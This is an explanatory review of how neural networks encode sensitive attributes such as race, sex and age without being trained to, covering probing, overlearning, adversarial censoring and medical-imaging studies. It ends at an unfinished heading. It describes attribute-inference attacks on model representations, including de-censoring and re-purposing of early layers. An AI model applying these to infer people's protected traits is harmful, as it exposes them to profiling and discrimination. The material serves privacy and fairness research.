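# Sensitive attributes that AI models encode without being trained to: how they arise, how they are found, and what happens when they are removed

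## What does it mean for a model to encode an attribute it was not trained to detect?

Machine learning models convert their input into long lists of numbers before producing an answer, and those numbers often carry information the models were not trained to extract. If the information concerns a person's age, sex, ethnicity or sexual orientation, researchers say that the model encodes a sensitive attribute, a property that can expose someone or lead to discrimination if it is inferred. The encoding is incidental when the attribute was not part of the training objective, the measure of success that the model is trained to improve.

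Song and Shmatikov (2019), in *Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes*, trained a small network only to tell men from women in photographs of faces. They then used the numbers that the network computes just before its answer to predict each person's race. These predictions were right 62.2% of the time, compared with 42.5% for always guessing the most common race.

### From input to representation

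A neural network is made of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, combines them using weights set during training, and outputs a new list. Song and Shmatikov's network starts with a photograph of 50 by 50 pixels with three colour values each, or 7,500 numbers, and reduces these to 64 before classifying the photograph as "man" or "woman". The list a layer outputs is the model's representation of the input at that layer, and each number in it is an activation.

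*Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* (Glocker, Jones and colleagues, 2023) divides such a network into a backbone, which builds the representation, and a prediction layer, which multiplies each number in the final representation by a weight and adds up the results. A weight can be at or near zero, so the representation can contain information that has little or no effect on the answer.

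An embedding is a representation that someone takes out of the model and reuses. A hospital might run its brain scans through a large pretrained model once, save the resulting lists of numbers, and build later tools on those instead of the scans.

Transformer language models, the type behind most chatbots, work on tokens (words or pieces of words) and keep a running list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream. In Llama-2-Chat 13B, an open chatbot from Meta, this list holds 5,120 numbers per token. Every layer adds to the list twice, once from an attention step that brings in information from other tokens and once from a small network that works on the token alone. *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, a short technical note, explains that changing the list at one layer also changes what later layers add, because they process the list in non-linear ways.

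### How a probe works

A probe is a small classifier that predicts an attribute from a representation. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) compares probes to thermometers placed at many points in a model that take readings without changing it.

The researcher first freezes the model, so that its weights no longer change. She runs a set of inputs through it and saves the activations at one layer, together with a label for each person, say "woman" or "man". Then she fits a logistic regression, which computes

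p = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the list of activations, w is a list of weights of the same length, b is a constant, and σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Fitting means choosing w and b so that p is high for the women and low for the men. She then tests the probe on people whose data she did not use for fitting. One patient may have many medical scans, so Glocker and colleagues keep all of a patient's scans on the same side of the split between fitting and test data.

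In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) applied the method to the residual stream of Llama-2-Chat 13B. They fitted probes for a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status at every layer, using 80% of their conversations and keeping 20% for validation. The best accuracies ranged from 94% to 98%. However, Garg (2026) found in *How High Is 0.6?* that a classifier given only the wording of the conversations does about as well.

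Geometrically, if each person's activations h are a point in space, the weights w are an arrow through that space, and w · h measures how far along the arrow the point lies. A linear probe succeeds when one group tends to lie further along the arrow than the other. Researchers call this arrow a linear direction. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) notes that they also use such directions to steer a model, which means adding the arrow to the activations while the model runs to push its behaviour one way.

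Suppose a network that detects fluid around the lungs ends in two activations, and its prediction layer adds them and reports fluid when the sum is above 6.

| Person | First activation | Second activation | Sum | First minus second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana (woman) | 5 | 4 | 9 | +1 |
| Bea (woman) | 2 | 1 | 3 | +1 |
| Carl (man) | 4 | 5 | 9 | −1 |
| Dan (man) | 1 | 2 | 3 | −1 |

Neither activation alone is enough to tell a person's sex. The first, for example, is 5 and 2 for the women and 4 and 1 for the men. But the difference between the two activations separates the women from the men, and a logistic regression fitted to these four people will have weights of equal size and opposite sign, such as +1 and −1. The diagnosis depends only on the sum of the activations, so sex makes no difference to the output even though a probe can predict it perfectly. Glocker and colleagues also describe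 this arrangement, in which two tasks use the same features but weight them differently. They consider such a model potentially safe to use even though its representation predicts the attribute.

A perfect fit on four people is very weak evidence that a model encodes an attribute. There are three ways to divide four people into two pairs, and a straight line can separate the pairs in two of the three, so random labels would often fit perfectly too. This is much more likely with 5,120 activations instead of two, so only accuracy on new people is good evidence.

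Suppose two new women have activations (6, 4) and (3, 4), giving probe scores of +2 and −1, and two new men have activations (1, 3) and (2, 5), giving scores of −2 and −3. If everyone above zero counts as a woman, the probe gets three out of four right, or 75%, compared with 50% for naming the same sex every time. Real data are rarely so balanced. In CheXpert, a public collection of chest X-rays that Glocker and colleagues use, 78% of the scans come from patients who identify as White, so a classifier that always answers "White" is 78% accurate without using any information from the scans. This figure is the majority baseline, and accuracy is hard to interpret without it.

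Many studies therefore report AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (often just AUC). It equals the chance that a probe scores a randomly chosen woman above a randomly chosen man. The four new people form four woman-man pairs, and the woman scores higher in each, so the AUROC is 1.0. Accuracy was only 75% because the cut-off was in the wrong place. If the first man had scored +1, one of the four pairs would be in the wrong order and the AUROC would be 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 whatever the mix of classes. *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets* (Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues, 2024) showed in simulations that the measure stays stable even when one class outnumbers the other 99 to 1.

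### Three situations that sound alike

Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained networks to identify patients' race from X-rays and reached AUROCs of 0.91 to 0.99 on X-rays from outside the training data. Predicting race from body-mass index alone gave 0.55, barely better than guessing. The high scores establish that the images contain information about race, but not that a network trained to find pneumonia would pick it up.

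*Quantifying privacy risks in foundation model representations of brain MRI* (2026) took brain-scan embeddings from five models, none of them trained to predict sex, and fitted a classifier to predict sex from each model's embeddings. Balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy within each sex and so has a baseline of 0.5, ranged from 0.68 to 0.95. On each dataset the five models faced the same task, so much of the spread must come from differences between the models. The same attribute in an image can therefore be easier to recover from one model's representation than from another's.

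A language model can also put the attribute into words, in which case no probe is needed to find it. In an example from *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), a user describes lifting heavy weights at the gym, and the model, made to fill in a Wikipedia-style infobox about the user, enters "Male". *Beyond the Name* (2026) tested language models on de-identified résumés and found that the models recovered the intended ethnocultural group 75.7% of the time overall. With the faintest cues, the rate varied from 8.6% to 69% depending on the model.

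### Encoded, used, expressed

In *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026) define a model as encoding an attribute if one can predict the attribute from the model's representation better than chance. They add that this depends on the data as well as the model. Suppose a representation records only whether a patient is ill, and a hospital has as many men as women, with 60% of the men and 20% of the women ill. Guessing "man" for the ill and "woman" for the healthy is right 70% of the time, so the model encodes sex by this definition. If the patients were chosen so that men and women had the same illness rate, the same frozen model would no longer encode sex.

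A model uses an attribute if changing the information about it inside the model changes the output. A probe cannot show this, as Belinkov (2021) explains in *Probing Classifiers*. The researcher trains the probe separately, after the model is finished, and the probe's success depends on what is in the representation, regardless of what the rest of the model does with it. A model expresses an attribute when the attribute shows in what the model says or decides.

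A model can encode an attribute without expressing it or making much use of it. The brain-scan models encode sex but do not express it, because they output only an embedding. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (Robbani, 2026) compares how the language model Mistral-7B arranges 169 demographic groups internally with how differently those groups answer Pew Research Center surveys. In some of the model's attention heads (the parallel units that make up an attention step), the two patterns matched fairly well, with rank correlations of up to 0.63. Yet the model hardly used this information when predicting answers, since swapping the entire identity in the prompt moved its predictions by less than 2% of their error. Direct edits to the activations did reveal one clear causal pathway, for a pair of attributes whose groups the model arranges poorly.

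It is more troubling for the user when a model uses an attribute without openly expressing it. Chen and colleagues asked Llama-2-Chat about travel to Hawaii, and the answer included both direct and connecting flights. When they steered the model's activations along a direction representing low socioeconomic status, the answer was that no direct flights were available. A user could not tell from that reply that socioeconomic status had affected it. Because the researchers changed the activations themselves, the experiment shows that the output can depend on this direction, but not how often it does in ordinary conversation. They also found that the probes that detected an attribute most accurately did not provide the best directions for steering. For gender, the more accurate type of probe reached 94% accuracy, and steering with it changed the answers as intended on 80% of test questions.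 The other type reached 91% accuracy and changed the answers as intended on 93% of questions.

If a model names an applicant's ethnic group when asked, that proves little about whether it uses the group to rank résumés when nobody asks. The guess can still have consequences. *DAIQ* (2025), an audit of demographic guesses that language models make from a user's question, points out that other software may log such guesses and build profiles that users cannot inspect or correct. Using an attribute isn't necessarily harmful, though. For example, a model may consider age when it estimates the risk of heart disease, as a doctor would.

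### What the labels are

All of these results depend on labels, and the studies use different kinds. Gichoya and colleagues use patients' self-reported race, and define race as a social, political and legal construct, not a biological one. Face datasets mostly rely on annotators who look at a picture and pick a category. Khan and Fu (2021), in *One Label, One Billion Faces*, trained classifiers on four such datasets with equivalent category names and found that each classifier assigned people to the categories differently. The classifiers were most likely to agree that a person labelled White was White if the person was blond. Maluleke, Thakkar and colleagues (2022), in *Studying Bias in GANs through the Lens of Race*, acknowledge this subjectivity more openly by calling their labels "perceived race" and giving annotators a "Cannot Determine" option.

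Sometimes the label involves no human judgement of the individual. *Addressing Racial Bias in Facial Emotion Recognition* (2023) used self-reported race for one dataset and a race classifier's output for the other. In text experiments, a researcher may use names that census records link mostly to one group, so the label describes the typical bearer of the name. Chen and colleagues had language models play users of a given age or gender. A probe trained on those conversations learns to recognise a language model's imitation of a man, which may differ from how men write.

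A probe that predicts annotators' guesses shows that the representation carries something about appearance, but claims about identity or ancestry need more evidence. Self-reported labels do not remove every difficulty. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* found that networks predicted age and sex well from heart ultrasound videos, but predictions of race were weaker, transferred poorly between institutions, and seemed to depend on other patient characteristics that happen to differ between racial groups.

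Despite these faults, the labels make sensitive attributes a good test of unintended learning. Most of what a model might learn without being trained to has no labels to check against. But hospitals record age and sex for their own reasons, so a researcher can use those records to test whether a model encodes either attribute, even though it wasn't trained to predict them. She can also check that the attribute doesn't simply track the label the model was trained on. In Song and Shmatikov's face photographs, the association between gender and race was 0.035 on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect), so a representation that encoded only gender would have been almost no help in guessing race.

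## What did the first systematic experiments find?

The gender classifier was one of seven networks that Song and Shmatikov tested. They trained each network to predict one property, then tried to infer a different property from its last layer before the answer. They used the term "overlearning" for what they found, which is that a model trained for a simple objective also learns sensitive attributes that are statistically unrelated to that objective. A year earlier, in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, Elazar and Goldberg (2018) had found that networks trained on tweets also encoded demographic attributes. They also found that a popular method for removing these attributes left traces of them behind.

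### What the representations revealed

Song and Shmatikov examined a privacy scheme called model partitioning. A phone runs the first layers of a model and sends only the resulting representation to a server, which computes the answer, so the photograph never leaves the phone. But if an attacker at the server has labelled photographs of other people and can run them through the phone's part of the model, the attacker can train a classifier on the resulting representations and apply it to the ones that users send. Song and Shmatikov's classifier was a small network with two hidden layers, which can find patterns that a linear probe misses.

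| Data | Trained to predict | Inferred attribute | Cramér's V | Majority baseline | Attack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health records | Raised mortality index | Age band | 0.149 | 16.0% | 32.5% |
| UTKFace photographs | Gender | Race | 0.035 | 42.5% | 62.2% |
| FaceScrub photographs | Gender | Identity | 0.044 | 1.4% | 33.7% |
| Places365 photographs | Indoors or outdoors | Type of scene | 0.052 | 1.4% | 31.0% |
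| Tweets | Author's age | Author | 0.134 | 6.9% | 38.5% |
| Yelp reviews | Review score | Author | 0.033 | 15.9% | 33.1% |
| PIPA photographs | Identity | Whether two heads come from one photo | not given | 68.5% | 88.0% |

The attack beat the baseline every time, though most of its accuracies were modest. It got race wrong for more than a third of the faces. The face classifiers were also tiny by later standards, with three convolutional layers (layers that scan an image for local patterns) and two ordinary ones.

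The figure of 0.035 for gender and race is Cramér's V, a measure of association. Some of the other values are puzzling. Each person in FaceScrub has one gender label, so identity determines gender completely, and the usual formula would give 1, not 0.044. This dependence doesn't explain the attack's 33.7% success rate at guessing identity, because knowing someone's gender can at most double the rate, from 1.4% to 2.8%. UTKFace is a cleaner case, since neither gender nor race determines the other.

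The source of the information is less clear in Places365 and PIPA. Those networks started from layers already trained on ImageNet, a large general collection of labelled photographs, and such layers may recognise a kitchen before they are trained to tell indoors from outdoors. Song and Shmatikov also do not report the same attack on an untrained network for any of the seven cases. Even random weights pass on some information about a photograph, so it's unclear how much the training added.

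The health records contained 112 features per patient, not including age, but the attack still picked the correct age band out of nine twice as often as the baseline. Bingham, Arussy and Aran report a similar recovery in *SOMnibus*, without any training target. Age and income emerged as main axes of embeddings built from survey and census data that excluded both.

Song and Shmatikov then trained the gender classifier on faces of a single race. They ran White, Black, Asian and Indian faces through it and fitted the attack as before. The attack's accuracy was between 60.8% and 62.0%, depending on which race the classifier had trained on, almost the same as with mixed training data. The leak therefore did not depend on racial variation in the training data. The experiment does not show that the classifier formed a category of race, because the attacker still needed labelled faces of every race.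 The leak may arise because features that help to tell men from women also differ by race, or because the network preserves much of the information in the photograph.

Elazar and Goldberg had dealt with correlation by selecting their data. They trained networks to predict whether a tweet had contained a positive or a negative emoji, or whether it had mentioned another user. They deleted the emojis and mentions from the text, and balanced the tweets so that a guess at either the task label or the author's attribute would be right 50% of the time. A new classifier still recovered race with 64.5% accuracy from the emoji network and 71.5% from the mention network. From the mention network, accuracy was 60.1% for gender and 59.4% for age group (under 35, or 35 and over).

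"Race" here is a label that an automatic method had assigned from each author's location and wording, so the classifier was separating African-American English from Standard American English. Networks trained directly on that distinction reached 83.9% accuracy. DeepMoji, a published network trained to predict emojis in 1.2 billion tweets, gave 84.7%, so the distinction could be predicted about as accurately from a widely used model as from networks trained to make it.

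When Elazar and Goldberg skewed the data so that one group had written most of the positive tweets and the other most of the negative ones, leakage of race from the emoji network rose from 64.5% to 73.5%. Balancing the data therefore reduces leakage but does not eliminate it. *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough* (2018) similarly reported that, for photographs, balancing how often each gender appeared with each label did not meaningfully reduce how much the models exaggerated the link between gender and label.

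### Training a network to hide the attribute

Both teams tried to remove the attribute by adversarial training, in which a second network tries to detect the attribute while the first learns to make it fail. Song and Shmatikov write the objective as

min over E, C; max over D: average of [γ · log p(s | z) − log p(y | z)]

For the face classifier, the layers of the encoder E turn a photograph into the representation z. The classifier C predicts gender, y, from z, and the adversary D predicts race, s, from z.

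- log p(s | z) is the logarithm of the probability that D assigns to the person's actual race. It is 0 when D is certain and right, and negative otherwise. Training adjusts D to raise it and E to lower it.
- −log p(y | z) is the ordinary penalty for predicting gender badly. Training adjusts both E and C to lower it.
- γ sets how much hiding race counts compared with predicting gender.

Suppose that with one encoder, D gives the right race a probability of 0.9 and C gives the right gender 0.95. With γ = 1, the bracket is −0.105 + 0.051 = −0.054. A second encoder hides race better, so the probabilities are 0.5 for race and 0.9 for gender, and the bracket is −0.693 + 0.105 = −0.588. This is lower, so training favours the second encoder, although it predicts gender slightly less well. With γ = 0.05, training favours the first.

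In Elazar and Goldberg's experiments, the adversary's accuracy fell to about 50%, which is chance level. They then froze the encoder and trained a new classifier with the same architecture on the same tweets. It recovered race with 56.0% accuracy from the emoji network and 63.1% from the mention network, gender with 58.5% and age with 57.3%. On tweets not used in the adversarial training, accuracy for race from the emoji network rose to 59.7%. During adversarial training, the encoder keeps changing and only has to defeat the adversary's current weights. Once the encoder is frozen, a new classifier has time to learn to use the information that remains.

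Larger adversaries, a heavier weight on the adversary and several adversaries at once each reduced the leak in some settings, but none worked best everywhere or removed it. Five adversaries lowered the 56.0% to 54.8%, and with ten the network could not learn its main task. Elazar and Goldberg suspected that rare words were part of the reason, because training seldom updates the numbers that represent them. Words in the tweets that new classifiers consistently got right were indeed rarer. But when they combined parts of a leaky and a well-guarded network, most of the leakage came from the part that reads the words in sequence rather than the part that stores these numbers.

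Song and Shmatikov added an attack on censored representations, which they call de-censoring. The attacker first trains a network to predict the attribute from raw inputs. A second, small network then learns to convert each censored representation into the features that the first network computes for the same input, and the attacker predicts the attribute from the converted features. The only information the conversion uses about the target is its censored representation, so any gain reflects information that censoring left in place.

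| Data | Main task, before → after censoring | Attribute, before → after censoring | Attribute after de-censoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health records | 84.3% → 80.2% | 32.5% → 32.0% | 32.6% |
| UTKFace | 90.4% → 90.2% | 62.2% → 53.3% | 59.4% |
| FaceScrub | 98.8% → 97.9% | 33.7% → 30.2% | 40.4% |
| Places365 | 91.4% → 90.8% | 31.0% → 12.6% | 19.7% |
| Tweets | 76.2% → 58.0% | 38.5% → 34.3% | 36.6% |
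| Yelp reviews | 57.8% → 56.8% | 33.1% → 27.3% | 31.4% |
| PIPA | 77.3% → 52.0% | 88.0% → 70.0% | not given |

Censoring barely affected the face classifiers' performance, while the tweet classifier lost 18 points on its own task and its leakage fell by 4. For race in UTKFace, de-censoring recovered about two thirds of what censoring had hidden. In FaceScrub, it did better than the original attack on the uncensored network, so that attack's 33.7% was not the most an attacker could extract. Raising γ did not help either, and for UTKFace and Yelp it made the attribute easier to infer.

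Song and Shmatikov also tried a method that limits the mutual information (a measure of statistical dependence) between the representation and the attribute. On PIPA, main-task accuracy fell to 29.6%, and the attack was still right 82.0% of the time. On Places365, the method reduced the attack's accuracy to 2.3% and lowered main-task accuracy by only 1.6 points. An attacker who knew only whether a scene was indoors could be right up to 2.7% of the time, and de-censoring raised the attack's accuracy only to 3.1%. Their general claim that censoring cannot prevent overlearning without destroying accuracy is therefore stronger than their results support.

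### Where in the network the information lies

Most censoring methods apply only to the last layer, but someone who has the whole model can start from any layer. Song and Shmatikov kept the trained early layers, attached new ones and trained the combination to predict the sensitive attribute, using 2% to 10% as much data as the original training. This re-purposed model was more accurate than one trained from scratch on the same small sample, by 7 to 15 points at identifying people in FaceScrub and by 7 to 13 points at identifying who wrote a tweet. Song and Shmatikov write that re-purposed models always did better, but on the health records these models did worse in three of five comparisons.

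After moderate censoring of the FaceScrub model's last layer, a model re-purposed from the third layer still beat one trained from scratch by 7.4 points. Stronger censoring of the first layer blocked re-purposing but lowered performance on the gender task by 4.5 points, and a further increase in strength lowered it by 45 points.

To see why early layers are so useful for other tasks, Song and Shmatikov compared networks trained for gender with networks trained for the sensitive attribute. They used linear centred kernel alignment (CKA), which can be written as

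CKA(X, Y) = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

X and Y hold the two networks' activations for the same photographs, one row per photograph, with each column's average subtracted. The bars mean the square root of the sum of squared entries. CKA is 1 if the two representations arrange the photographs identically apart from rotation and overall scale, and 0 if they have no linear relation. The early layers of the two networks became very similar soon after training began, but the early layers of one had little in common with the late layers of the other. In FaceScrub, even the late layers resembled each other.

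They also trained one gender classifier on faces of 50 people and another on faces of 500, using the same number of photographs for each. The network that saw 50 people stayed closer to its random starting point. They conjecture from this that varied data push a network towards general features that also serve other tasks. They measured how far the representations moved, but do not report whether the network trained on 500 people revealed more about race or identity.

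Their experiments showed that attributes could be recovered from these small networks, that the censoring they tried usually left much of this information in place, and that the trained layers could speed up learning of a new task. Their explanation remains a conjecture, as does the idea that overlearning is unavoidable. They write in their conclusion that it "may be intrinsic" to some tasks. They advise regulators to control how people apply models, since it may be impossible to list everything a model has learned.

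### What later work made of the results

The text results for gender and age mostly failed to carry over to other data. In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes Revisited* (2019), Barrett, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues, including Elazar, tested the gender and age classifiers on tweets from other collections and on blogs, hotel reviews and social media posts. Accuracy was mostly within three points of 50%, even for networks without adversarial training. The classifiers had apparently learned quirks of one collection, which would not tell an attacker much about anyone outside it. They did not retest race, and they note that their finding does not overturn the main point of the 2018 study, that adversarial training does not always remove what it appears to remove. Song and Shmatikov also fitted and tested each attack within a single dataset, so their numbers may not carry over to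 other data either.

Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, asked instead whether networks use the attributes they encode. They tested classifiers on people who break the usual link between attribute and label, and checked whether a classifier did worse than one trained without that link. By this measure, adversarial training brought no significant improvement on Elazar and Goldberg's two tasks. They also proved, for a simplified linear case, that the adversary can be equally accurate whether the encoder hides the attribute or keeps part of it. Training may produce the encoder that keeps part of it, because that encoder separates the main task's classes more widely. An adversary that can't exceed 50% accuracy is therefore weak evidence of removal, and some later methods use a direct formula instead of an adversary.

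Panwar, Tater and colleagues (2020) adopted the term overlearning in *Reducing Overlearning through Disentangled Representations by Suppressing Unknown Tasks*. They generated images with every combination of shape, colour, size, position and background in equal numbers, so correlations between these attributes could not explain the results. A 22-layer network trained only on shape also revealed size with 97.3% accuracy and position with 99.98%. Accuracy for colour was 51.3%, which they call very low, but guessing among seven colours would give 14%.

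The attack became routine in security research. Liu, Wen and colleagues (2021), in *ML-Doctor*, included it among four standard attacks and ran it on five types of image network. It was about 72% accurate against ResNet18, a larger network trained on celebrity photographs. Two common privacy defences, adding noise during training and training a new model on the old one's outputs, did not stop it.

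*The Fundamental Limits of Least-Privilege Learning* (Stadler, Kulynych and colleagues, 2024) partly answers the question of whether overlearning is intrinsic. Stadler and colleagues point out that Song and Shmatikov based their claim that overlearning is intrinsic on a few experiments and ignored what the task's own label reveals. For example, in the photographs that Stadler and colleagues used, the label "attractive" is correlated with perceived gender, so any accurate prediction of the label reveals something about gender.

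They then proved a limit on how well a representation can hide everything other than its task label. If a representation raises accuracy on its task from 50% to 90%, a factor of 1.8, it must also help an attacker guess some other attribute better by at least about the same factor, beyond what the label reveals. The proof assumes that no input makes its label completely certain, as when people disagree about whether a face is smiling. The leaked attribute could be any conceivable one, including an artificial one, so the proof does not show that a gender classifier must reveal race. In their experiments, censoring the attribute that leaked most made another leak more.

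Researchers now often test a protection method with attackers trained after the method is fixed, as Elazar and Goldberg had urged. *TEMPER* (2026), on face-recognition embeddings, does this with several attackers, reports the most successful one and checks whether it also works on other datasets. The result can depend on how strong the attacker is. *Privacy-Preserving Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding with In-Loop Concept Erasure* (2026) compared networks that encode images for transmission. With a standard attacker, an adversarially trained network leaked less than an unprotected one (0.552 versus 0.564). With a larger attacker trained for ten times as long, the two leaked almost the same amount (0.571 and 0.572).

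## What do image models encode about age, sex and race?

The early experiments mostly used photographs and text, where a human observer can often guess the attribute too. Guessing is harder with medical images. Gichoya and colleagues describe a tacit belief among radiologists that it is almost impossible to tell a patient's race from a scan. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*. They asked three radiologists, each with more than ten years' experience of chest imaging, to judge sex, age and race from 480 chest X-rays drawn equally from each group. The radiologists did fairly well on sex, much worse on age, and barely better than guessing on race.

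### Race in medical images

Gichoya and colleagues trained networks to recognise race in several kinds of scan. The table gives the AUROC for identifying Black patients, first on held-out patients from the same collection and then on other collections.

| Images | Patients | Same collection | Other collections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays (three collections) | 208,991 | 0.98–0.99 | 0.96–0.98 |
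| Chest CT | 512 | 0.96 | 0.87 and 0.90 |
| Neck X-rays | 997 | 0.91 | not tested |
| Hand X-rays | 691 | 0.87 | not tested |
| Mammograms | 27,160 | 0.81 | not tested |

A network could reach such scores by detecting something else that differs between racial groups, so Gichoya and colleagues tried to predict race from the most likely of these differences, without the images. Body-mass index was almost useless. Diagnoses scored at most 0.61, breast density 0.54, and breast density with age 0.61. Age, sex, disease and body size together scored 0.65, compared with more than 0.95 for the X-rays.

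The signal also persisted within subgroups of patients, with AUROCs between 0.92 and 0.99 within bands of body-mass index and between 0.91 and 0.95 among patients with no disease finding. Cutting off the brightest pixels removes much of the detail in bone, but the AUROC was still 0.96 on MIMIC-CXR, a public collection from a Boston hospital. Training on images from a single hospital site or a single type of equipment also made little difference.

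One result fits less well. After training on a version of MIMIC-CXR with an equal distribution of diseases, the AUROC was 0.75, far below the usual 0.98. The article lists this figure but does not discuss it in the main text. Balancing a dataset usually means discarding images, which could explain part of the drop. Disease may also contribute more than the diagnostic labels can show, since they record only whether a condition is present, not what it looks like.

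Degrading the images had surprisingly little effect on the networks' performance. The AUROC was above 0.95 at 160 by 160 pixels, and the networks did better than chance even at 4 by 4. Adding noise lowered the AUROC to between 0.74 and 0.80, and blurring lowered it to between 0.64 and 0.72. When Gichoya and colleagues filtered out the broad shapes and kept only fine texture, the networks still performed well, even on images so degraded that the radiologists on the team could not tell they were X-rays.

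The signal for race is spread across the X-ray. In *Reading Race*, a preprint of the same study, Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues (2021) blanked out one ninth of each image at a time, and the networks scored 0.90 or 0.91 whichever ninth was missing. When given only one ninth, they scored between 0.60 and 0.88, with the lowest score for the bottom centre. The team never identified the features the networks relied on.

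### What disease-detection networks pick up

All of these networks were trained with race labels, so their results don't show whether a network trained to find disease also encodes race. Banerjee and colleagues came closer to testing this in the preprint. They trained a network to detect disease in MIMIC-CXR, froze it, and replaced its last layer with a new one trained to predict race. The AUROC was 0.80 for Asian, 0.84 for White and 0.86 for Black patients.

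They concluded that disease models are likely to learn cues related to race and use them in their decisions. The journal article no longer lists this test, but it still says that models "appear to make use of this capability" to produce different health outcomes. It bases that claim on disparities reported by other studies. Its own experiments do not test whether a disease model uses race.

Glocker and colleagues examined whether the test can support such a conclusion. The test, which they call SPLIT ("supervised prediction layer information test"), amounts to a linear probe on a network's final representation. They applied it to four versions of the same network. Two were trained to detect 14 conditions in the CheXpert X-rays, one on all patients and one only on patients who identified as White. A third was trained to classify everyday photographs from ImageNet, and the fourth was untrained,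 with random weights.

| What the network had learned from | White | Asian | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-rays of all patients | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| X-rays of White patients only | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Everyday photographs | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Nothing (random weights) | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

The network trained on photographs had never processed an X-ray, so it cannot have learned to extract race from one, but its AUROCs for race are within 0.01 of the main disease network's. The random network achieves more than half of the disease network's gain over chance. If encoding means only that a probe beats chance, all four networks encode race, including the random one, which has learned nothing. Results for sex were similar, with AUROCs above 0.90 for both disease networks and the photograph network.

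Linear probes on a network trained to detect disease also miss much of the available information about race and sex. Glocker and colleagues trained another network on disease, sex and race together. Its AUROC was about 0.17 higher than the probes' for race and 0.07 higher for sex. It was no better at detecting disease, which suggests that knowing a patient's race or sex adds little to these diagnoses. The size of the gap between the probes and the joint network counts against another explanation, that the disease network already had all the demographic information it needed.

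A positive SPLIT result is therefore necessary but not sufficient to show that a network uses race. To look for signs of use, Glocker and colleagues compared the disease network's error rates across groups. They set its threshold for "no finding" so that it wrongly gave this label to 20% of all scans that should not have received it. For Black patients, the rate was 23% on CheXpert and 25% on MIMIC-CXR, using a network trained on that dataset.

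Such a gap need not come from the model, because Black patients in these collections are younger on average and differ in disease prevalence. Glocker and colleagues therefore resampled the test scans so that the racial groups were equal in size and similar in age and disease prevalence. The rates for Black patients fell to 20% and 21%. But a gap remained for pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs). On the resampled CheXpert test set, the network detected 72% of cases in Black patients and 78% in White patients.

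They then inspected the representations with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which a set of points varies most. In the disease network, the direction of greatest variation separated healthy from ill patients. Plots of the first four directions showed no obvious grouping by sex or race, but younger patients clustered near "no finding", which is unsurprising because age is strongly related to disease.

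The network trained on all three tasks encoded sex along the strongest direction, disease along the second, and race mainly along the third and fourth. These directions are at right angles, so a network can encode sex and race strongly while keeping them largely separate from disease.

Statistical tests found weaker patterns that the plots did not show. Black patients differed from the other groups along the disease network's second direction and in its output scores for pleural effusion. Glocker and colleagues found no strong evidence that the network uses race, but say their method could miss weak links. Differences in how often doctors misdiagnose each group could also distort the labels, and redrawing the test set cannot correct for that.

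### Foundation models for chest X-rays

Many newer systems begin with a foundation model, a large network trained once on a broad collection of data and reused for many tasks. Developers often train it without disease or demographic labels. Models in the DINO family learn from images alone, while those in the CLIP family learn to match images with their captions or reports.

In *Demographic Encoding Is Not Exposure*, Askari and Golnari (2026) fitted linear probes to three such models' embeddings of X-rays from 15,000 CheXpert patients. They averaged each patient's embeddings and tested the probes on patients not used to fit them. They divided age into four bands. They also audited fairness and privacy, which are discussed in a later section.

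| Model | Training material | Age | Race | Sex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAD-DINO | Radiology images | 0.90 | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| DINOv2 | General images | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.98 |
| BiomedCLIP | 15 million scientific images with text | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.89 |

RAD-DINO's training images included CheXpert, so Askari and Golnari treat its scores as an upper bound. On a second collection, NIH ChestX-ray14, RAD-DINO's AUROC was 0.87 for age and again 1.00 for sex.

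DINOv2 is a general-purpose model, yet age, sex and race can be predicted better from its embeddings than from those of BiomedCLIP, a biomedical model. Medical training is therefore not the main reason that these attributes are recoverable, which agrees with the result for Glocker and colleagues' photograph network. BiomedCLIP's embeddings are shorter, with 512 numbers instead of 768, and the two models used different training methods, so the comparison cannot show why their results differ.

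Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, found the same pattern in a larger dataset of 230,697 X-rays from 60,518 patients in MIMIC-CXR. They tested six models that had not been trained on MIMIC-CXR, four of which had been trained only on natural images. Linear probes predicted sex with an average AUROC of 0.942 and distinguished Black from White patients with an average AUROC of 0.83 (range 0.71 to 0.90).

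They also tested whether classifiers for ten X-ray findings, such as an enlarged heart, depended on this information. For each attribute, they used linear regression to estimate the part of the embedding that the attribute predicts, subtracted that part, and retrained the classifiers. Removing sex lowered the AUROC for the findings by less than 0.001 on average, and removing race lowered it by 0.0015. Removing heart failure lowered it by 0.018, although probes predicted heart failure less accurately (0.774) than either sex or race. Age was easy to predict, and removing it lowered the AUROC by 0.012.

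The strength of the link between an attribute and a finding accounted for about half the variation in these losses, while the choice of model made no detectable difference. The losses measure only how much linear classifiers trained on frozen embeddings use the attribute. A nonlinear classifier, or a model fine-tuned on the disease task, might use sex or race more.

### When the answer depends on the probe

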